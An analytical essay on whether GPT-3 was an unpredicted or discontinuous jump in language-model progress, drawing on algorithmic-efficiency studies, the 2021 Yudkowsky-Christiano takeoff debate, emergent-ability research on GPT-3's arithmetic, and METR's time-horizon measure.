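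Multiplied together, the separate gains implied that a modern Transformer was about 3.5 times as efficient as one built like the 2017 original. Training the older design as a whole showed that the modern one was only 1.33 times as efficient. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying the benefits claimed for individual inventions therefore overstates progress.

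Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size on the same web text. Above a floor of 1.9 nats, loss fell as the 0.067 power of compute for LSTMs, the 0.089 power for 2017-style Transformers, and the 0.093 power for modern ones. The Transformer's curve is steeper, so its advantage grows with compute. At around $10^{15}$ FLOP, an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach the same loss. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for 2023, the extrapolated advantage of even the 2017-style Transformer is 352 times.

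| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 compute | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | |

The second row refers to DeepMind's 2022 correction to Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, often called Chinchilla scaling after the model DeepMind trained. The DeepMind researchers found that laboratories following the earlier law were making models too large and training them on too little text.

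### Why a steady yearly rate is doubtful

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, 88% of the logarithmic gain came from two changes, and neither coincided with GPT-2 or GPT-3. GPT-2 used a design that was already more than a year old. OpenAI kept that design for GPT-3 and chose the model's size using advice that DeepMind later corrected. A model with a better balance of size and data could have matched GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute, according to the Chinchilla formula that Gundlach and colleagues use. This makes it harder to credit GPT-3's records to unusually efficient training.

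Their results also show how a steady trend of apparent progress can arise without any new methods. Their exponents imply that multiplying a Transformer's compute by 260, the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3, raises its advantage over an LSTM about sixfold. With LSTMs as the baseline, methods would seem to have become six times as efficient in 15 months, which is faster than Ho and colleagues' average rate. There would be no improvement over a baseline that used GPT-2's design, since only the amount of compute had changed.

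Ho and colleagues had a similar problem with simpler calculations. They tracked how much compute later models needed to match an older model's performance on WikiText-103. The compute needed halved every 5.9 months when the older model was GPT-2, but every 14.9 months when it was Megatron-LM.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from the first version of the Gundlach study to calculate how growth in compute affected the rate of algorithmic progress. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, that requirement would have halved about every 13 months, and almost all of the progress would still have come from the Transformer. Forethought adds that Gundlach and colleagues may understate the role of scale. They treat mixture-of-experts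 models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a constant twofold gain, but two other studies found sevenfold and twentyfold gains that grew with compute.

The main weakness of the 2023 estimate is that it extends the curves by more than five orders of magnitude, because the LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic. In Gundlach and colleagues' own checks, changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total gain from 3,360 times to anywhere between 485 and 35,860 times, even if the curves still match the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP. The conclusion that the Transformer and the rebalancing make up most of the gain is more secure than the total, because it holds in every case.

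The measured gap between Transformers and LSTMs could be too large or too small. Researchers have spent years learning to tune Transformers at large scale and far less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on the later tokens of a passage. Longer passages would probably have favored the Transformer more.

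The total is also further from the earlier estimate than the reported gap of 6.5 times. Gundlach and colleagues got that gap by comparing their 3,360-fold gain for 2012 to 2023 with the 22,000-fold gain in the Ho study. But Ho and colleagues calculated 22,000 for the nine years from 2014. If compute requirements halved every eight months for eleven years, the gain would be over 90,000-fold, about 28 times the Gundlach estimate.

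### Size, methods and data together

A more general difficulty is that scale and methods improved at the same time, often in the same laboratories. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the Ho formula treats all laboratories as having the same methods in a given year. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and the quality of a laboratory's methods may affect how much data and compute it chooses to use.

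The fit underestimates efficiency gains if the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, because it attributes some of the improvement from methods to data. It overestimates them if good methods let laboratories compete with less data. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true efficiency gain of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

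The first case plausibly describes OpenAI in 2019, which trained GPT-2 on much more text than earlier record-holders had used and also selected that text for quality. The formula includes the number of words but not their quality. Some of the 46.3% of progress to GPT-2 that it attributes to more data may therefore be due to better data, so the 95% attributed to scale may be too high.

There is also evidence that the study errs in the opposite direction, by overstating progress in methods. Experiments that hold methods fixed give a data exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04. If their formula underestimates the benefit of data, it attributes the remaining progress to the passage of time. Whitfill's first guess is that the study overstates the rate of progress in methods by a factor of nine, which would make the halving time over six years instead of about eight months.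 Whitfill warns that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the range of model sizes in their data. Still, Epoch AI concedes that the assumption of equal methods is clearly false and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relaxes that assumption for later models by estimating each company's efficiency separately. It finds that scaling alone accounts for more than the entire gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, between Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. This supports the view that scale drives most of the progress among the largest models, but the comparison begins three years after GPT-3.

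Separating the effects of better data and better algorithms requires experiments. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounted for most of the measured gains. Patel and Han tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest collection was OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They trained each model with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP and scored it on ten fairly easy tests, since loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text.

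Over the six years, newer data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Changing both at once was equivalent to about 15 times as much compute, or 1.57 times a year, so here too the separate gains don't simply multiply. The yearly figure is barely above the bottom of the Ho study's revised interval. Patel and Han think larger models would gain less from careful filtering and more from newer recipes, because many inventions only help at scale.

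Data quality did not improve steadily either. The Pile, which appeared after GPT-2 and draws on 22 sources including medical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse in these tests than OpenWebText. Patel and Han think its specialized text helped little on tests written in everyday English, but they expect its larger size to help bigger models. OpenWebText's text was selected the way OpenAI had selected GPT-2's, so its better results give some support to the suspicion that GPT-2 benefited from the quality of its data as well as the quantity.

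## Whether smooth perplexity hid sudden gains on tasks

Most of the improvement in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came from scale, but few of the people surprised by GPT-3 had been following its loss. They noticed that it could add numbers, answer questions and pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. On some of these tasks, accuracy rose steeply from one model size to the next while loss fell smoothly. Part of the steepness comes from how testers score answers, and average scores across many tasks rise much more gradually. Still, hardly anyone seems to have predicted which abilities GPT-3 would have, which is a fair criticism of perplexity even if no trend broke.

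### The dispute of 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021) published a long exchange about whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, expected a sudden change. Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected a slightly weaker AI with large effects of its own to come before any extremely powerful one. In the comments, Matthew Barnett posted his chart of Penn Treebank records, from which he had concluded that GPT-3 came a year or two early. Gwern Branwen replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank.

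Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* clearly separates Branwen's two objections. One was that it was notable that the trend continued at all. He sees progress as a series of S-curves, each of which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, so a trend continues only if somebody finds the next curve. Many people had expected plain scaling to stop working, and GPT-3 showed that it hadn't. Astral Codex Ten accepts this point but doubts, probably rightly, that it weakens Christiano's position, since progress can depend on particular discoveries and still be gradual.

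Branwen's other objection is harder to answer. He wrote that nothing about a loss of 0.80 bits per character marks it as the level at which a model becomes useful, when a model at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. OpenAI's researchers may have believed in scaling, but in 2015 they could not have said that interesting behavior would begin at around a billion parameters. Branwen listed questions that a perplexity chart doesn't answer, including at what loss a model could break into computers, how large it must be before it learns well from examples in a prompt, and which ability comes next. He guessed that the curve is smooth because it averages over hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each with its own plateau and breakthrough.

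Astral Codex Ten restates the worry with invented numbers. If perplexity fell by one point a year, and models were useless at 80 but able to take over the world at 79, the gain would be gradual in perplexity but sudden in everything people care about.

Yudkowsky sided with Branwen. He wrote that people want to know when humans will land on the Moon, not whether human brain size has followed a smooth trend for a million years. He expected that somebody could find a few smooth curves even as the world ended, but he objected that nobody knew which point on a curve corresponded to which event. He thought one could learn this only by having watched the same history play out on other planets.

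Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to extrapolate the number of jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or scores on any existing benchmark. Critics who thought these were the wrong measures could propose others, and if they couldn't, he doubted that they had a testable view. Barnett made the same demand: "Predict a discontinuity. Operationalize everything and then propose the bet." Yudkowsky admitted that this was difficult. He could point out that GPT-3 had started to be useful through prompting, without retraining, but a statement like that is a poor basis for a bet, and the right milestone is much easier to pick afterward.

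One participant found it a bit suspicious that the things said to jump were hard to measure while the continuous ones were easy, and argued that missing forecasts discredit a theory only if its supporters had tried to make some. Edouard Harris answered that arithmetic is easy to measure, and that GPT-3 had improved greatly at it in a single increase in size. He agreed that nobody seemed to have tried to make such forecasts, but thought this was probably because nobody could, since predicting a model's abilities from its scale would be a very valuable skill. Both views of the missing forecasts have some merit, but the arithmetic example is more useful because performance on it has been measured.

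### GPT-3's arithmetic

Brown and colleagues tested all eight sizes of GPT-3 on arithmetic problems in plain language, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", with solved examples earlier in the prompt. The five largest models scored as follows.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7B | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7B | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13B | 55.5% | 8.4% |
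| 175B | 100% | 80.4% |

Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters, more than two doublings, raised accuracy on two-digit addition by about 7 percentage points. The next doubling, to 13 billion, raised it by 44 points. Accuracy on three-digit addition was still below 10% at 13 billion parameters, but the full model answered four in five problems correctly. Someone who had seen only the models up to 6.7 billion parameters would have had little reason to expect either jump, even with the loss curve.

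GPT-3 still got most longer sums wrong, answering about a quarter of four-digit additions and 9% of five-digit ones correctly. The largest GPT-3 model did about as well on five-digit sums as the 13-billion-parameter model did on three-digit sums. Accuracy seems to follow a similar curve for each sum length, with the rise starting at a larger model size for longer sums, roughly as Branwen described.

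Average accuracy rose much more smoothly. Brown and colleagues averaged GPT-3's accuracy over 42 benchmarks and found that the zero-shot average improved steadily with model size, while the few-shot average rose faster. They described scaling on most tasks as relatively smooth, and warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. If one of the 42 benchmarks jumped from 8% to 80%, the average would rise by only 1.7 points. A smooth average is therefore good evidence that most tasks didn't jump together, but it can't rule out jumps on a few of them.

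Some of GPT-3's large gains still left it behind other systems. CoQA tests whether a model can answer questions in a conversation about a passage, with scores from 0 to 100 for how closely the words of its answers match the correct ones. GPT-2 scored 55, and GPT-3 scored 81.5 zero-shot and 85.0 few-shot. Neither model was trained on the task, but the best fine-tuned systems already scored above 90. Even the largest GPT-3 model struggled on some reading-comprehension tests and on ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another.

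### Whole answers and single digits

In 2022, Jason Wei and co-authors called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences. They defined the term more exactly for few-shot prompting, where performance must stay at the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rise well above it. GPT-3's arithmetic was one of their examples.

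In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these leaps come from how the tasks are scored. An answer usually counts as right only if all of it is right, so a model can get steadily better at the parts of an answer for a long time before it gets many whole answers right.

Suppose the answers to a set of sums have five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Write $\ell$ for its loss per digit, so that $p = e^{-\ell}$. Then

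$$\text{share of whole answers right} = p^5 = e^{-5\ell}.$$

Now suppose that each increase in model size raises $p$ by 15 percentage points.

| Model | Digits right | Loss per digit (nats) | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 35% | 1.05 | 0.5% |
| Second | 50% | 0.69 | 3% |
| Third | 65% | 0.43 | 12% |
| Fourth | 80% | 0.22 | 33% |
| Largest | 95% | 0.05 | 77% |

The same models improve in a straight line when measured by correct digits, but when measured by correct answers, the two smallest score close to zero and the largest scores 44 points higher than the next largest. This jump comes from the scoring method, as nothing special happened to the largest model.

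The same arithmetic in reverse gives a rough idea of how much this explains for GPT-3. If the answers to three-digit sums all had three digits, and each digit were independent, the share of digits right would be the cube root of the share of answers right. That gives 18% at 1.3 billion parameters, 20% at 2.7 billion, 21% at 6.7 billion, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion.

The final leap is much smaller when measured by the share of correct digits, which roughly doubles while accuracy rises tenfold. That is a gain of about 13 points per doubling of model size. But the step from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters still stands out, because the share rises 23 points in one doubling after rising only 3 points over the previous two or so. On this estimate, all-or-nothing scoring explains some, but not all, of the suddenness of GPT-3's gains in arithmetic.

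The estimate is crude because about half of three-digit sums have four-digit answers, a missed carry can spoil several digits at once, and GPT-3 often handles two or three digits as a single token. OpenAI also trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether accuracy on three-digit sums rose evenly across that range or jumped somewhere within it. Harris made a related point in 2021 that gradual improvement can look sudden when laboratories increase model size in big steps.

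Schaeffer and co-authors found mostly smooth curves when they replotted such results with continuous measures, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). They allowed that some real discontinuities might exist. Their objection supports Christiano's side on whether people could have predicted the leap, because a tester who had tracked partial credit on small models could have extrapolated from those scores. It is a weaker answer to Branwen, who was talking about usefulness. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, so the whole-answer score is what matters to a user, and that score did rise from 8% to 80%.

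### Jumps that scoring doesn't explain

Later work has found some sudden gains that remain when the scoring method changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Zhengxiao Du and co-authors, who proposed defining emergence by pre-training loss instead of model size. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They reported that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, with continuous scores as well as all-or-nothing ones.

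Both sides of the 2021 dispute can cite this result. It supports Branwen's claim that abilities can appear suddenly at levels of loss where the loss curve shows nothing unusual. But Du and co-authors also found that models with the same loss performed about equally well on tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. If that holds generally, loss is a good guide to ability once the thresholds are known. In 2020, researchers lacked a record of what models could do at each level of loss.

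Sheng Lu and co-authors concluded instead that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning (learning from the examples in a prompt), memory and knowledge of language. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also covers this explanation. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a version of the argument in which larger models get predictably better at using examples and, after further training, at following instructions. One ability improving smoothly would then look like many new abilities.

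This fits some of what Brown and colleagues found, since the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores often grew with model size. It doesn't fit GPT-3's arithmetic very well. Even with no examples in the prompt, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from about 15% at 13 billion parameters to 77% at 175 billion. Instruction tuning can't explain this rise either, because the GPT-3 of 2020 had not been instruction-tuned.

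*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. The paper argues that the models reorganized internally, because a scoring artifact should not show up in so many continuous measures together. This is a reasonable argument against the view that scoring explains every jump. But the models are small, and word length is very different from arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about whether any such reorganization happened between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

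*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) lists multi-step reasoning and few-shot translation as examples of emergent abilities, but notes that researchers still dispute whether they appear suddenly. Loose use of the word "emergent" makes the dispute harder to settle. *Large Language Models and Emergence* points out that some papers call an ability emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. GPT-3 had many such abilities, but an ability can improve gradually even without explicit training for it.

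### Forecasting task scores

If task scores vary regularly with loss, a smooth loss curve can help predict them. Someone on Barnett's side of the argument cited a Google chatbot paper that found a nearly linear relationship between perplexity and people's ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were. The same person expected few measures to behave very differently, but conceded that arithmetic might.

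Lukas Finnveden had already tried to make such forecasts in December 2020. He related GPT-3's scores on groups of benchmarks to its loss, then extended the curves to the losses that larger models should reach. This was close to what Branwen said nobody was doing, although it came after GPT-3.

In 2024, David Owen tested how well training compute predicts scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, his predictions of the average score on a set of hard tasks were off by about 6 percentage points. His predictions for individual tasks were typically off by about 18 points.

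Christiano could therefore have predicted a broad average fairly well, and Branwen was right that individual tasks are much harder to predict. The largest step between GPT-3 models, from the 13-billion-parameter version to the full model, increased compute around 13 times, about as much as the step Owen tested. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose by 72 points over that step, four times Owen's typical error for a single task. So the gain in arithmetic was unusually abrupt even for an individual task, and it is a poor guide to GPT-3's abilities in general.

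Another commenter in 2021 used Go to describe what a useful forecast would need. Ratings of Go programs rise fairly smoothly, so drawing a horizontal line on the chart at the rating of human champions lets one predict roughly when programs will start beating them, even though the number of wins over champions will go from zero to many in a short time. Nobody had drawn such lines on the Penn Treebank chart to mark the perplexity at which a model can add, write a program, or earn money.

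The perplexity trend still has some value for forecasting. A participant who defended perplexity compared it to the steady growth in transistors per chip. People couldn't use that growth to predict when the iPhone would appear, but they could predict that computing would become extremely cheap and that more surprises would follow. Similarly, a forecaster in 2019 who trusted the loss curve could have expected a much more capable model without being able to list what it would do.

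### GPT-2 and GPT-3 on METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later devised a measure of ability that covers both GPT-2 and far stronger models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. They estimated it by fitting an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

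$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the time people take on a task, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, which is one half when $t = h$.

Across the leading models from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every 207 days. *AI Doubling Rate*, which reproduces METR's data, lists 2.4 seconds for GPT-2, 8.9 seconds for the model that represents GPT-3, and 36.3 seconds for GPT-3.5 in March 2022.

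GPT-3's horizon was thus 3.7 times as long as GPT-2's, a gain of 1.9 doublings, which would take about 13 months at the overall rate. OpenAI announced GPT-3 just over 15 months after GPT-2, so by this measure GPT-3 was two or three months behind the trend and shows no sign of a jump. The series begins with GPT-2, so it can't show whether GPT-2 was a jump.

These early points are uncertain, partly because OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3. Kwa and colleagues instead tested davinci-002, which OpenAI advertised as an equivalent replacement, and gave it GPT-3's release date. If davinci-002 was better than the original, GPT-3 belongs lower on the chart.

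The horizon estimates for the two models also depend almost entirely on 66 very short tasks, which Kwa and colleagues wrote because their other tasks took people a minute or more. In one, the model must pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Many of the tasks are multiple-choice, so a model that guesses will get some right, and guessing may account for much of a two-second horizon. Few tasks fall between the short set and the longer ones, and success rates drop abruptly between the two sets.

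On the other hand, Kwa and colleagues wrote the short tasks without knowing how any model would do on them, so they are less likely to have shaped the early trend by accident. They also fitted a trend to models from 2023 onward without the short tasks, extended it backward, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the extrapolation covers four years and relies on a small number of models.

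Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. If their tasks are easier for models than most tasks of the same length, every model's horizon will be too long. Such errors partly cancel in a comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3, so the ratio of 3.7 between their horizons is probably more reliable than either horizon alone.

Later revisions haven't retested the early points. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the task collection from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR carried over their old values and got the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days under both versions. That match is weaker evidence than it appears, since both versions use the same values for the first three points.

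The revision cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. An error of that size in GPT-3's horizon would shift it by about eight months in either direction, enough to turn a slight delay into a lead of half a year but far too little for a ten-year jump. A correction in March 2026 mattered less. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

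A smooth trend in time horizon can hide sudden gains on single tasks, just as a smooth loss can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. As models improve, they presumably go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on many individual tasks, but at different times for different tasks. This is close to Branwen's picture of many small breakthroughs averaging into a smooth curve. The average is still regular, which is why Christiano was comfortable extrapolating.

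### Unpredicted or discontinuous

The two sides in 2021 were often arguing about different things. A result is unpredicted if nobody forecast it, and discontinuous if it lies well off an established trend. GPT-3's arithmetic was clearly unpredicted in any detail. Branwen asked whether anyone in 2018 had said what a model with 1.5 billion parameters would do, or that larger ones would learn from examples in a prompt, and Barnett answered that he knew of no one. (Yudkowsky did credit Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, with having clearly called GPT-2 and GPT-3 in advance, but that was a forecast of success in general.)

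The jump in arithmetic may not count as a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because that measure requires a trend over time. Accuracy rose sharply with model size, but there was no series of yearly records for language models on three-digit sums, and the smaller models began near zero, a case that AI Impacts excludes. Revenue raised the same difficulty. One commenter suggested that GPT-3 was the first commercially successful language model, so revenue went from nothing to something soon after it appeared. Barnett replied that this happens with every new product.

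GPT-3 is close to the trend in METR's time horizon, but nobody could have used that trend to predict GPT-3, because METR introduced the measure five years later. This supports Yudkowsky's remark that somebody can always draw a straight line in hindsight, once they know which graph to draw. Forecasts from the trend could be tested only after METR published it in March 2025. So far its main fault is that it may be too slow. METR's revised estimate is that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days for models since 2023.

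Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a measurable question to disagree about. They each estimated the probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano started below 4%, then settled on 8% after looking through some past exams. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems.

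Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's. Taking his 16% at face value, he gave the result twice the probability Christiano did, which is a modest reason to trust him more. Both men had thought a gold medal by 2025 unlikely. The gold medal that year was not obviously a jump, though, because Google DeepMind's systems had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad and finished one point short of gold.
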